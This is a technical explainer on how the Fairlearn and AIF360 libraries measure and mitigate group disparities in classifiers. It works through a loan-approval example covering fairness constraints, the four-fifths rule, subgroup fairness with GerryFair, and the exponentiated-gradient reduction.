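# Fairlearn and AIF360: how reduction-based bias mitigation works and where it stops working

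## What Fairlearn and AIF360 are and what they expect of a model

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) are open-source Python libraries for measuring and reducing differences in how a machine learning model treats groups of people. Both measure these differences by calculating the model's results separately for each group. To reduce them, both supply algorithms, called mitigation methods, that alter the training data, the training itself or the final decisions. The libraries are usually applied to models that make yes-or-no decisions about people from tabular records, such as whether to grant a loan.

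Fairlearn started at Microsoft in May 2018 and moved to independent governance in 2021 (Weerts, Dudík et al., *Fairlearn*, 2023). IBM released the first version of AIF360 in September 2018. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey, Hind et al., 2018) describes a package of nine mitigation algorithms from the research literature and more than 71 metrics, intended to help companies use the research and to give researchers one place to compare their algorithms. AIF360 still has the larger catalog of methods, but Fairlearn has more written guidance on the social setting of a model. Weerts and colleagues argue that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system, because some causes of unfairness lie in society rather than the software, and that sometimes the right decision is not to deploy the model.

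Fairlearn's developers focus on two kinds of harm. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for one group than for another, such as when a vision system makes more errors on images of women with darker skin. An allocation harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* gives lending as a typical example.

### Measuring a loan model group by group

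Suppose a bank trains a model to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and plans to approve everyone predicted to repay. To check the model, the bank runs it on 200 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The attribute that separates the groups, such as sex or race, is called the "sensitive feature" in Fairlearn and the "protected attribute" in AIF360.

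| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, the model approves | 48 | 24 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, the model approves | 8 | 6 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive prediction, which here is an approval. For group A, it is (48 + 8) / 100, or 56%. The true positive rate is the approval rate among people who repaid, and the false positive rate is the approval rate among people who defaulted.

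A disparity is the difference or ratio between groups on one of these rates. In the example, the selection rates differ by 26 percentage points, and their ratio is 0.54. The true positive rates differ by 20 points, because the model rejects 40% of reliable borrowers in group B and 20% in group A. Accuracy differs by only two points, so a bank that compared only accuracy would miss these disparities.

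The rates are not independent of one another. If the base rate is the share of a group that repaid, then

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

The model approves 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 30% of group B. With group A's true and false positive rates, it would approve 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of group B, still 12 points less than group A because a smaller share of group B repaid. A bank therefore has to decide whether it wants equal selection rates (demographic parity) or equal true and false positive rates (equalized odds) before it picks a method.

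The toolkits report disparities a little differently. Fairlearn's main tool, the `MetricFrame` class, takes the true outcomes, the predictions and the sensitive feature, and computes any metric for each group. The user can then ask for differences or ratios between groups. AIF360's metrics usually treat one group as "privileged" and subtract its rate from the other group's, so a negative number means that the other group has the lower rate. One common AIF360 metric, the average odds difference, is the mean of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. In the loan example it is −15 points. In a demonstration notebook from AIF360, an ordinary logistic regression that predicts high incomes from US census records had an accuracy of 80.4% and an average odds difference of about −27 points between women and men.

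Deleting the sensitive feature from the data does not solve the problem. Fairlearn's developers point out that ZIP code correlates well with race in the United States, and a model will pick up race through it and other features. The bank also needs the sensitive feature to compute the table above.

### The estimator contract

Both toolkits follow the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. A model in scikit-learn is an object called an estimator, and all estimators use the same names for their functions. Mitigation methods rely on a few of these functions.

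- `fit(X, y)` trains the model on a table of features `X` and a list of known outcomes `y`. For the bank, each row of `X` describes one borrower, and `y` holds 1 for repayment and 0 for default.
- `predict(X)` returns a decision for each row.
- `predict_proba(X)` returns probabilities, such as a 70% chance of repayment. Some classifiers offer `decision_function` instead, which gives a score that is not a probability.
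- `sample_weight` is an optional argument of `fit` with one number per row, which sets how much that row counts. For most models a weight of 2 has the same effect as a second copy of the row.
- `clone(estimator)` makes a fresh copy. As scikit-learn's *clone* page defines it, the copy has the same parameters and has not been fitted on any data.

Cloning matters because calling `fit` again normally overwrites what the object learned the first time. Fairlearn's main reduction, `ExponentiatedGradient`, trains the bank's model repeatedly under different weights, for up to 50 rounds by default. It has to keep the results, so each round needs its own object.

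These few functions are enough for a toolkit to treat the model as a black box. Fairlearn's reference page for `ExponentiatedGradient` requires only that the base estimator, meaning the model inside the wrapper, implement `fit(X, y, sample_weight)` and `predict(X)`. The reduction changes the inputs to `fit` and uses the output of `predict` to adjust the weights for the next round. It doesn't need the model's formula, its parameters or any gradients used in training. The bank can therefore replace a logistic regression with boosted decision trees from the XGBoost library without changing the mitigation code. Scikit-learn calls objects built this way meta-estimators, and its own `Pipeline`, which chains processing steps to a model, is one of them.

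Because the wrapper is outside the model, it cannot adjust a training run in progress. To produce a different model, it has to call `fit` again and complete another full training run.

Some models also meet only part of the requirements. Scikit-learn's nearest-neighbor classifier has no `sample_weight` argument, so a reduction cannot wrap it, although a method that only adjusts finished predictions can. Fairlearn's developers expect its mitigation algorithms to work with any image or text classifier that has `fit` and `predict`, but they have not studied these cases. According to Fairlearn's *v0.13.0* release notes, two of the main methods now accept input arrays with more than two dimensions, which removes one obstacle. AIF360's developers say their library is best suited to tabular data.

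The wrapper gives the bank another object with `fit` and `predict`, so the rest of its software can use it like any other model. The one departure from scikit-learn's conventions is that some of the methods produce randomized predictors, which can give the same applicant different answers on two calls. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* page warns of this and explains that many definitions of fairness cannot be met exactly without randomization.

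### Mitigation before, during and after training

Mitigation is possible because many different models can reach about the same accuracy while affecting groups very differently. The bank may therefore be able to narrow its 26-point gap in approvals while keeping overall accuracy near 79%. It can intervene at three stages. Preprocessing changes the data before training. In-processing, which Fairlearn's developers also call in-training, builds the fairness requirement into training. Postprocessing changes the decisions based on the trained model's output without changing the model itself.

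| When | Fairlearn | AIF360 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | `CorrelationRemover`, `PrototypeRepresentationLearner` | Reweighing, disparate impact remover, learning fair representations, optimized preprocessing, FairAdapt* |
| During training: reductions | `ExponentiatedGradient`, `GridSearch` | Exponentiated gradient reduction, grid search reduction |
| During training: other methods | Adversarial classifier and regressor | Adversarial debiasing, prejudice remover, meta fair classifier, GerryFair classifier, SenSeI*, SenSR* |
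| After training | `ThresholdOptimizer` | Equalized odds, calibrated equalized odds, reject option classification, deterministic reranking |

*Only in AIF360's scikit-learn-compatible interface.

**Before training**, Fairlearn's `CorrelationRemover` removes the linear relationship between the sensitive feature and every other column. It subtracts the mean from the sensitive feature, fits a linear regression of each other column on the result, and keeps the residual, the part the regression does not explain. It then drops the sensitive column. Suppose the average income is $50,000 in the bank's group A and $40,000 in group B, with equally many people in each. The method lowers every income in group A by $5,000 and raises every income in group B by the same amount, so both averages become $45,000. The parameter `alpha` sets how much of the correction to apply. At 0.5, each shift is $2,500 and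 half the gap remains. The method removes only the linear relationship. If incomes in group A are more spread out, they remain so, and a decision tree can still use very high or very low incomes as a clue to group membership. Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide therefore recommends the method mainly for linear models and their close relatives.

`PrototypeRepresentationLearner`, added to Fairlearn in version 0.13.0, replaces the columns altogether. It learns a small number of reference points, called prototypes (two by default), and describes each applicant only by how close they are to each prototype. The new columns are the softmax of the negative distances, which turns the distances into positive numbers that add up to one. It chooses the prototypes to minimize a weighted sum of the error in reconstructing the original data, the error in predicting the outcome, and an approximation of the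 difference in selection rates. The object can predict outcomes itself or pass its new columns to another model. Both it and AIF360's "learning fair representations" implement a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues.

Reweighing, the simplest of AIF360's preprocessing methods, leaves the columns and outcomes untouched and gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight:

weight = (share of the group × share of the outcome) ÷ share of the combination.

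If the bank used its 200 borrowers as training data, each group and each outcome would make up half of the data. If group and outcome were unrelated, a quarter of all borrowers would be group A members who repaid. The actual share is 30%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.30 = 0.83. Group B members who repaid make up only 20% and get a weight of 1.25. Defaulters get 1.25 in group A and 0.83 in group B. After weighting, each group has 50 repayments and 50 defaults. The method needs only one training run, but like the reductions, it requires a model that accepts `sample_weight`.

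The disparate impact remover edits feature values but keeps the order of people within each group, so the highest earner in group B stays the highest earner in that group. Optimized preprocessing edits the recorded outcomes as well as the features. It learns random changes that trade off fairness between groups, the distortion of any one person's record, and closeness to the original data. FairAdapt adjusts the data using a causal model that the user must supply.

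In-processing methods reduce bias during training. The two reductions wrap any suitable estimator and retrain it under changing weights. Most of the other in-processing methods come with their own model or training objective, so the bank would have to replace its existing model. The prejudice remover adds a penalty for discrimination to the training objective. The meta fair classifier takes the fairness metric as an input, and the GerryFair classifier is designed for fairness across many subgroups instead of a few broad groups. SenSeI and SenSR are designed for individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar results. The adversarial methods in both libraries train a neural network against a second one, which is trained to predict the sensitive feature from the first one's predictions. AIF360's *Algorithms* page also lists an `ARTClassifier` under in-processing, but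 this is an adapter for models from another library and does not mitigate bias by itself.

**After training**, Fairlearn's `ThresholdOptimizer` treats the model's predictions as scores and finds a separate cutoff for each group. AIF360's equalized odds method computes probabilities for changing decisions in each group, and a variant does this for models with calibrated scores, meaning scores that match observed frequencies. Reject option classification applies only to borderline cases. For example, among applicants with an estimated 45% to 55% chance of repayment, the bank would approve those in group B and refuse those in group A. Deterministic reranking is for ranked lists of candidates, so it doesn't apply to the loan example.

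Bellamy and colleagues note that postprocessing is easy to apply to an existing classifier because it needs no retraining. A bank that bought its model from a vendor and cannot retrain it may choose postprocessing for this reason.

### Current releases and the code they share

The table of AIF360's methods combines two interfaces. The older one works with AIF360's own dataset objects, and the newer one follows scikit-learn. AIF360's *Getting Started* guide says the newer interface is preferred and that all future development will happen there. But the *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* omits some methods, including the disparate impact remover, optimized preprocessing, the prejudice remover and the plain equalized odds method. Anyone who wants those has to use the older interface.

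That future development has been slow to arrive. Fairlearn's FAQ lists the latest releases as Fairlearn 0.14.0, from June 2026, and AIF360 0.6.1, from April 2024. Neither toolkit has a newer release as of early December 2026. PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, shows nothing after 0.6.1 for AIF360. Fairlearn's developers have started on 0.15.0, which appears as a development version in the project's *Installation and version guide*, but have not released it. The changes in 0.14.0 were mostly maintenance, such as support for Python 3.13.

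Fairlearn's FAQ lists Python 3.11 or later, while AIF360's installation notes cover Python 3.8 to 3.11. A team that wants both libraries in one environment should therefore use Python 3.11.

The choice of toolkit matters less for the reductions than the table suggests. AIF360 added them in version 0.4.0, in March 2021, and its release notes describe them as algorithms from Fairlearn (AIF360, 2021). AIF360's exponentiated gradient and grid search methods wrap Fairlearn's `ExponentiatedGradient` and `GridSearch` classes. In AIF360's older interface, each class wraps AIF360's scikit-learn version, which in turn wraps Fairlearn's. Both toolkits therefore run the same implementation, so a bank can't treat matching results from the two as independent confirmation.

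## Choosing a fairness constraint that the toolkits can enforce

Before running a reduction, a bank has to decide which disparity to limit and how much of it to tolerate. In Fairlearn, the bank passes this decision to the reduction as a constraint object, such as `DemographicParity` or `EqualizedOdds`. AIF360's version of the reduction accepts the same parity constraints by name, according to its notebook *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn*.

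### The available constraints

In the formulas below, h(X) is the model's decision about an applicant with features X, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. Y is the actual outcome, where 1 means repayment, and A is the applicant's group. P is a probability, E is an average, and the vertical bar means "among". The formulas follow Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide, and each must hold for every group a.

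Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a] = P[h(X) = 1]

Demographic parity addresses allocation harms and ignores the recorded outcomes, which is an advantage when those records are suspect. Fairlearn's developers give the example of a company that trains a hiring model on past job evaluations. If biased managers rated women poorly, a model can predict the ratings accurately and still be unfair to women. But a bank could select carefully in group A, approve the same share of group B at random, and still satisfy demographic parity. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018), the paper behind Fairlearn's reductions, names this as a known flaw.

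True positive rate parity compares only people with a good outcome:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = 1] = P[h(X) = 1 | Y = 1]

The harm here is that qualified people lose an opportunity. The bank's model violates this constraint because it has a 20-point gap in true positive rates.

False positive rate parity requires people with Y = 0 to receive positive predictions at the same rate in every group. It matters most when a positive prediction is a burden, as when a court's risk model flags a defendant as likely to reoffend. For the bank, a false positive is an approved loan that the borrower fails to repay.

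Equalized odds combines the two:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y] = P[h(X) = 1 | Y = y], for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. Approving group B applicants at random would therefore violate it, unless the model also approved group A applicants at random and at the same rate. A model that predicts every recorded outcome correctly always satisfies equalized odds, so the constraint offers no protection if those outcomes are biased.

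Error rate parity requires the model to be wrong equally often in each group:

P[h(X) ≠ Y | A = a] = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

Error rate parity addresses quality-of-service harms. It gives wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equal weight, so a model would satisfy it if its only mistakes were 20 wrongful approvals in group A and 20 wrongful refusals in a group B of the same size.

Bounded group loss sets a ceiling instead of requiring equality:

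E[loss(Y, h(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ

Bounded group loss requires the average loss in each group to stay at or below a ceiling ζ (zeta) that the user chooses, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the truth. This constraint also addresses quality-of-service harms. Suppose a bank's model has an error rate of 20% in group A and 22% in group B. The bank could satisfy error rate parity by making the model worse for group A, but it can meet a ceiling of 21% only by making the model better for group B. The ceiling may be too low for any available model to meet.

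Bounded group loss comes from *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019), which deals with predictions of numbers such as risk scores. The paper also covers a version of demographic parity for these predictions, but bounded group loss is the only regression constraint in Fairlearn's guide.

### The common linear form

Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2018 that they could write the parity constraints as one system of inequalities:

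Mμ(h) ≤ c

Here μ(h) is a list of moments. A moment is the average of some function of the prediction over a fixed part of the data, called an event. For demographic parity, the function is the prediction itself, and the events are "belongs to group A", "belongs to group B" and "everyone". For equalized odds, the events also involve the outcome, such as "belongs to group A and repaid". For error rate parity, the function is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. The matrix M specifies which moments to add and subtract, and c holds the tolerance for each inequality. For bounded group loss, each row of M selects one group's average loss, and c contains ζ.

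Fairlearn's guide works through an example with ten people, five in group "a" and five in group "b". The model selects three people from a and one from b. The selection rates are therefore 0.6 and 0.2, and the overall rate is 0.4. Demographic parity becomes four inequalities:

| Comparison | Row of M (a, b, everyone) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a minus everyone | 1, 0, −1 | +0.2 |
| b minus everyone | 0, 1, −1 | −0.2 |
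| everyone minus a | −1, 0, 1 | −0.2 |
| everyone minus b | 0, −1, 1 | +0.2 |

Each group needs two rows because an inequality limits deviation in only one direction. Fairlearn's `gamma` function returns these four results, and `difference_bound` sets the values in c. With a bound of 0.01, the first and last rows each exceed the limit by 0.19. The reduction gives each row a penalty weight and increases it while the row still violates its constraint.

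Every row compares a group with the overall rate, so `difference_bound` does not directly limit the gap between two groups, which can be up to twice the bound. With a bound of 0.2, the model in the example would pass although its groups are 0.4 apart. The bank's selection rates of 56% and 30% are each 13 points from the overall rate of 43%, so its original model would pass unchanged with a bound of 0.13. To guarantee a gap of no more than 5 points on the training data, the bank would need a bound of 0.025.

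The factor of two is a worst case, and with two groups it applies only if they are equally large. If 90% of applicants belonged to group A, the overall rate would be close to group A's rate, and the distance from group B's rate to the overall rate would be 90% of the gap between the groups. A bound of 0.05 would then limit that gap to about 5.6 percentage points.

### Ratio bounds and the four-fifths rule

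Fairlearn can also express the tolerance as a ratio. The user sets `ratio_bound` to a number r above 0 and no greater than 1, and the constraint becomes

r ≤ (group's rate ÷ overall rate) ≤ 1/r

A Fairlearn constraint object takes either a difference bound or a ratio bound, but not both. The `ratio_bound_slack` parameter, which is zero by default, loosens the ratio bound.

A ratio bound of 0.8 in Fairlearn is weaker than the US four-fifths rule. That rule, an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline for employee selection, requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most-selected group's rate. Fairlearn's bound compares each group with the overall rate instead. If the overall rate is 40%, a bound of 0.8 allows one group to be at 32% and another at 50%, a ratio of only 0.64. In general, a bound of r guarantees a ratio of only r² between any two groups, so guaranteeing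 four-fifths takes a bound of about 0.895 or higher. A bound of 0.9 guarantees a ratio of 0.81.

The quantity in the rule is available as a metric called the demographic parity ratio, which Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* guide defines as the lowest group selection rate divided by the highest. For the bank, it is 0.54. The bank should check this metric after mitigation, even if it trained the model with a ratio bound. However, according to the online text *Group Fairness Metrics*, demographic parity is only very loosely inspired by disparate impact law, and satisfying it does not imply legal compliance.

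The choice between a difference and a ratio matters most when rates are low. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the example of a recidivism model with false positive rates of 2% for Black people and 1% for white people. The difference is only one percentage point, but Black people are twice as likely to be falsely labeled high-risk. They also proved that a limit on the ratio between two groups always limits the difference too, while a limit on the difference can leave the ratio almost unrestricted. They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. When they asked five sets of authors why they had used the difference in training, all five answered that earlier papers had done so.

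A ratio has its own weakness because it depends on which outcome the user counts. If two groups have approval rates of 98% and 99%, the ratio is 0.99, but their refusal rates are 2% and 1%, which gives a ratio of 0.5. Fairlearn's demographic parity constraint uses the rate of positive predictions, so a bank that codes approval as 1 would not see the ratio of 0.5.

### Why calibration and predictive parity do not fit

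In the linear form, the event must not depend on the model's decisions, which rules out two well-known criteria. Events such as belonging to group A or having repaid are allowed because the bank knows them before training and the model's decisions don't change them.

Predictive parity requires that approved applicants repay equally often in each group:

P[Y = 1 | h(X) = 1, A = a] is the same for every a

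Calibration requires scores to match repayment rates in every group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay. It conditions on the score the model gave, while predictive parity conditions on the model having approved the person. Agarwal and colleagues exclude both criteria because these events change whenever the model changes.

Reductions look for a randomized classifier, a mixture of models that draws one at random for each prediction. Suppose one model approves 10 of 100 applicants, of whom 9 repay, and another approves 90, of whom 54 repay. A mixture that uses each model half the time approves 50 people on average, so its selection rate of 50% is the average of the models' rates, 10% and 90%. The repayment rate among approved applicants is 90% for the first model and 60% for the second, but the mixture's rate is 31.5 ÷ 50, or 63%, rather than the average of 75%, because the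 second model approves more people and so counts for more. The method needs moments that average across the mixture as the selection rate does, because only then is the search for the best mixture a linear problem.

A fixed minimum is easier to handle than equality. The bank could require that at least 80% of approved applicants repay in each group, because this is the same as

E[h(X) × Y | A = a] − 0.8 × E[h(X) | A = a] ≥ 0

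Both averages are over fixed events. But Fairlearn has no ready-made constraint of this kind, and the bank would have to write its own.

These constraints also cannot guarantee individual fairness. A true positive rate of 70% in both groups doesn't determine which reliable borrowers get a loan, so two applicants with nearly identical records can receive different decisions. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, argue that averages over large populations guarantee an individual essentially nothing. Using smaller groups helps only up to a point, because if every possible set of people counted as a group, any imperfect model would be unfair to the set it misclassified. A bank that wants individual fairness needs another kind of method, such as AIF360's SenSeI or SenSR.

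### Why the bank cannot have every kind of fairness

Even criteria that fit the linear form can conflict. In the bank's data, 60% of group A and 40% of group B repaid. The table shows three hypothetical models for this population, with group A's figure before group B's.

| Model | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Approved applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 60% / 40% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
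| Equalized odds, with some errors | 56% / 44% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 86% / 73% |
| Demographic parity, with as few errors as possible | 50% / 50% | 83% / 100% | 0% / 17% | 100% / 80% |

The perfect model violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. To equalize selection rates at 50%, the bank has to refuse 10 reliable borrowers in group A and approve 10 people in group B who will default. It therefore makes 20 errors among 200 people, or 10%, even though it knows who will repay.

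The second model satisfies equalized odds but keeps the 12-point gap in selection rates that the base rates alone produce. For any model that satisfies equalized odds,

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model approves reliable borrowers and defaulters equally often. A model that did the latter would be useless to the bank.

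The last column shows that equalized odds conflicts with predictive parity here. Group B contains more people who will default, so the same 20% false positive rate means approving 12 defaulters in group B and 8 in group A. Approved applicants in group B therefore repay less often. When base rates differ, a model that satisfies equalized odds and approves at least some reliable borrowers can avoid this only if its false positive rate is zero.

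A user can combine several definitions in one reduction, but Agarwal and colleagues caution that their guarantees become vacuous if the definitions contradict each other. Loosening the bounds can make the definitions compatible. The second model would satisfy a demographic parity bound of 0.06, since each group is six points from the overall rate of 50%. In most cases, though, the bank has to decide which harm matters most. If it trusts its repayment records and mainly wants to stop refusing reliable borrowers in group B, true positive rate parity is the closest match. If it believes that past discrimination shaped those records, demographic parity is easier to justify.

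### Control features

A control feature lets the bank apply a constraint separately within parts of the data. Demographic parity then becomes

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, C = c] = P[h(X) = 1 | C = c]

where C is the control feature and c is one of its values. If the bank controls for income level, it compares high earners with high earners and low earners with low earners, but it does not compare the two levels with each other. All the parity constraints described above support this option. In Fairlearn's reference page for `BoundedGroupLoss`, the function that loads the data has no argument for control features.

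A control feature can hide the disparity the bank set out to remove. Suppose the model approves 70% of high earners and 20% of low earners in both groups, which satisfies the constraint exactly. If 80% of group A but only 20% of group B are high earners, the overall approval rates are 60% and 30%. Fairlearn's developers advise caution because historical bias has left income correlated with race and gender. The bank should be able to justify the control feature independently and should still report the overall gap.

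### Several sensitive features and small groups

Checking race and sex separately can miss serious disparities. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that gives a positive prediction only to Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the model selects half of each sex and half of each race. It therefore satisfies demographic parity for race and sex separately, even though it selects no Black women or white men.

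A clinical example shows a milder version. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *FairLogue*, examined a logistic regression that predicts which glaucoma patients will need surgery within six months of diagnosis. They calculated the gap between the highest and lowest group rates in three ways:

| Gap | By race | By gender | By race and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
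| True positive rate | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The largest gap in true positive rates was between white women, at 78%, and white men, at 45%. Splitting broad groups into smaller ones tends to widen the largest gap and can never narrow it, because a broad group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of its parts. Smaller groups also have noisier rates. Souligne and Subbian left out groups with fewer than 20 people, and in a further analysis they found that the disparities were consistent with chance once they accounted for the patients' other characteristics. They warn against reading this as proof of fairness, because race and gender were only weakly related to the outcome.

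Fairlearn's mitigation methods accept several sensitive features at once, including features with more than two values. The reductions treat each combination of values as a separate group. This prevents a model from satisfying the constraint for race and sex separately while favoring Black men and white women, and a bound that holds for every combination also holds for the broad groups. But the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, for which demographic parity needs 80 inequalities and equalized odds needs 160. With 2,000 training records, the average group has 50 people, and equalized odds splits those 50 again by outcome. Rates estimated from so few people have large sampling errors, so the reduction may lower accuracy to correct random differences.

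### GerryFair and very large numbers of subgroups

AIF360's `GerryFairClassifier` considers every subgroup that a linear rule on the sensitive features can define, rather than a list of groups fixed in advance. One such subgroup is everyone for whom a weighted sum of age and income is above some value. Training is a repeated game between two procedures. The Learner trains a model that balances accuracy against the violations found so far, and the Auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst violation and adds that violation to the Learner's list.

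Kearns and colleagues, who developed the method, weight each violation by the size of the subgroup. For false positive rates, the rule is

α × β ≤ γ

where α is the share of all people who belong to the subgroup and have a negative outcome, β is the difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate, and γ (gamma) is the limit that the user sets. AIF360 uses a limit of 0.01 by default. If α is 10%, this permits a difference of 10 points. If α is 2%, it permits 50 points. GerryFair therefore gives small groups much weaker protection than Fairlearn's constraints, which apply the same bound to every group whatever its size. The weighting is deliberate, because nobody can estimate the rates of tiny groups reliably.

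Kearns and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on four data sets with between 396 and 2,053 records. On one about crime in US communities, it reduced the worst weighted violation from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the model's error rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup with an α of 10%, that means a difference of less than 5 points instead of 26. They also ran a reduction that equalized false positive rates for each sensitive feature separately. On three of the four data sets, it left much larger subgroup violations than GerryFair did. The comparison did not include a reduction that treats combinations of features as groups, as Fairlearn can. All the results were measured on the training data, so they do not show how well the gains carry over to new people.

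Finding the worst subgroup is computationally hard in general, so the method uses fast approximations that can miss violations. The algorithm needed thousands of rounds to converge on a law school data set, and it had not converged on the Adult census data after about 180,000. AIF360 runs 10 rounds by default. Its example notebook, *demo gerryfair*, uses 500, described there as about a tenth of what the 2018 experiments needed. Anyone who uses the class should raise the default and check whether the violations have stopped falling.

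GerryFair can limit false positive, false negative or selection rates, but only one at a time. It supports only linear regression, support vector machines, decision trees and kernel regression, so a bank that wants to keep its XGBoost model cannot wrap GerryFair around it.

### Models with more than two classes

Suppose the bank wants its model to approve an application, refuse it or send it to a loan officer. Fairlearn's older *Mitigation* guide states that the reductions do not yet support multiclass classification. According to the current FAQ, however, `ExponentiatedGradient` and `GridSearch` support bounded group loss for any supervised learning task, including multiclass. The parity constraints are still limited to binary decisions. The bank could therefore cap each group's average loss, but it could not require equal approval rates in the three-way model.

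The older guide defines `ZeroOneLoss` as the absolute difference between outcome and prediction after Fairlearn clips both to the range from 0 to 1. If the bank codes its classes as 0, 1 and 2, clipping turns every 2 into a 1, so mistaking one of these classes for the other gives a loss of 0. With that definition, the bank would have to supply its own loss, which is 1 for any wrong class and 0 for the right one.

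The limit on parity constraints comes from Fairlearn's code, not the mathematics. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends Fairlearn's implementation to several classes by giving each class its own moments. Demographic parity then requires each group to have the same chance of approval, of refusal and of referral. Two groups and three classes produce 9 moments and 12 inequalities, all still linear. The code is public but separate from Fairlearn. The paper also offers a constraint that combines demographic parity with equalized odds. If the groups' base rates differ, a useful model can satisfy it only within some tolerance, as the loan example shows.

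### What the toolkits can measure but not enforce

Measurement is much less restricted than mitigation, because it needs only finished predictions. The bank can use `MetricFrame` to compare precision, which is the share of approved applicants who repay, and so check predictive parity even though no reduction can enforce it. It can also compute a confusion matrix for each group in its three-way model. Fairlearn's list of mitigation algorithms is much narrower:

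| Criterion | Measure by group in Fairlearn | Enforce in Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equalized odds | Yes | Reductions, `ThresholdOptimizer`, adversarial methods |
| True or false positive rate parity | Yes | Reductions, `ThresholdOptimizer` |
| Error rate parity | Yes | Reductions |
| Bounded group loss | Yes | Reductions |
| Predictive parity | Yes, through precision | No |
| Calibration | Yes, with a suitable metric | No |

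Fairlearn's `MetricFrame` accepts several sensitive features together. Souligne and Subbian describe both toolkits as largely designed for comparisons along a single attribute, which is too pessimistic about measurement in Fairlearn.

AIF360 includes several metrics that the reductions cannot target. For example, the generalized entropy index summarizes how unevenly a model distributes benefits across individuals, and differential fairness compares outcomes across all combinations of the sensitive features. The bank can use such metrics to look for side effects of the constraint it chose, but to fix a poor result it would have to change the constraint, the data or the model.

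## How the reduction turns a fairness constraint into repeated weighted training

`ExponentiatedGradient` enforces a fairness constraint by repeatedly reweighting and relabeling the training data, so the base estimator never receives the constraint itself. It assigns a penalty to each violation, converts the penalties into a label and a weight for every training example, and trains an ordinary weighted model. It then measures the new model's violations, adjusts the penalties and trains again. At the end, it combines the models into a randomized classifier. Agarwal and colleagues proved how close this classifier comes to the most accurate one that satisfies the constraint.

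### The constrained problem as a game

Let Q be a randomized classifier and err(Q) its error rate on the training data. Let γₖ(Q) be the result for row k of the constraint system, such as group A's selection rate minus the overall rate, and let cₖ be the tolerance for that row. The bank wants to

minimize err(Q) subject to γₖ(Q) ≤ cₖ for every k

An ordinary learner cannot solve this problem, because it minimizes a sum of errors over examples and has no place for a constraint on group averages. The reduction therefore moves the constraints into the quantity to be minimized. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier λₖ, a price of zero or more per unit of violation:

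L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × (γₖ(Q) − cₖ)

This expression is the Lagrangian. The bank's original model has an error rate of 21%, and its selection rate for group A is 13 percentage points above the overall rate. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a multiplier of 2 on that constraint, the violation adds 2 × (0.13 − 0.01) = 0.24 to the Lagrangian.

The right multipliers are unknown at the start, so the method finds them by treating the problem as a game between two players. One chooses the classifier to make L small, and the other chooses the multipliers to make L large. If the classifier violates a constraint, the second player can raise L by increasing that constraint's multiplier. The first player therefore does best by making as few errors as possible while satisfying the constraints. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

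Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a number B for computational and statistical reasons. With this cap, an equilibrium always exists because L is linear in both the model probabilities and the multipliers.

The multiplier player's best response is to set every multiplier to zero if all the constraints hold, and otherwise to put the whole budget B on the most violated constraint. The model player is minimizing, and a mixture of models can never have a lower objective value than the best single model in it, so the model player only needs to find one model. One call to a weighted learner finds that model, provided the learner is an oracle, meaning that it returns the best model for any set of weights.

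### From prices to labels and weights

To use a weighted learner, the reduction has to express L as a sum of costs over individual people. For demographic parity, only the difference between the multipliers on a group's two constraints affects the choice of model, so they combine into one number λₐ, which can be positive or negative. The constraint part of the Lagrangian is then, apart from a constant,

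Σₐ λₐ × (selection rate of group a − overall selection rate)

Suppose there are n people in total and group a makes up a share pₐ of them. Approving one more member of the group raises the group's selection rate by 1/(n × pₐ) and the overall rate by 1/n. Multiplying everything by n gives the extra cost of approving a person in group a:

δₐ = λₐ/pₐ − (sum of the λ values of all groups)

The two possible decisions about that person therefore have these costs:

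- Refusal costs 1 if the person repaid and 0 if the person defaulted.
- Approval costs δₐ if the person repaid and 1 + δₐ if the person defaulted.

The learner takes a label and a weight instead of two costs. The label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the absolute difference between the costs. In group a, people who repaid get a weight of |1 − δₐ| and people who defaulted get |1 + δₐ|.

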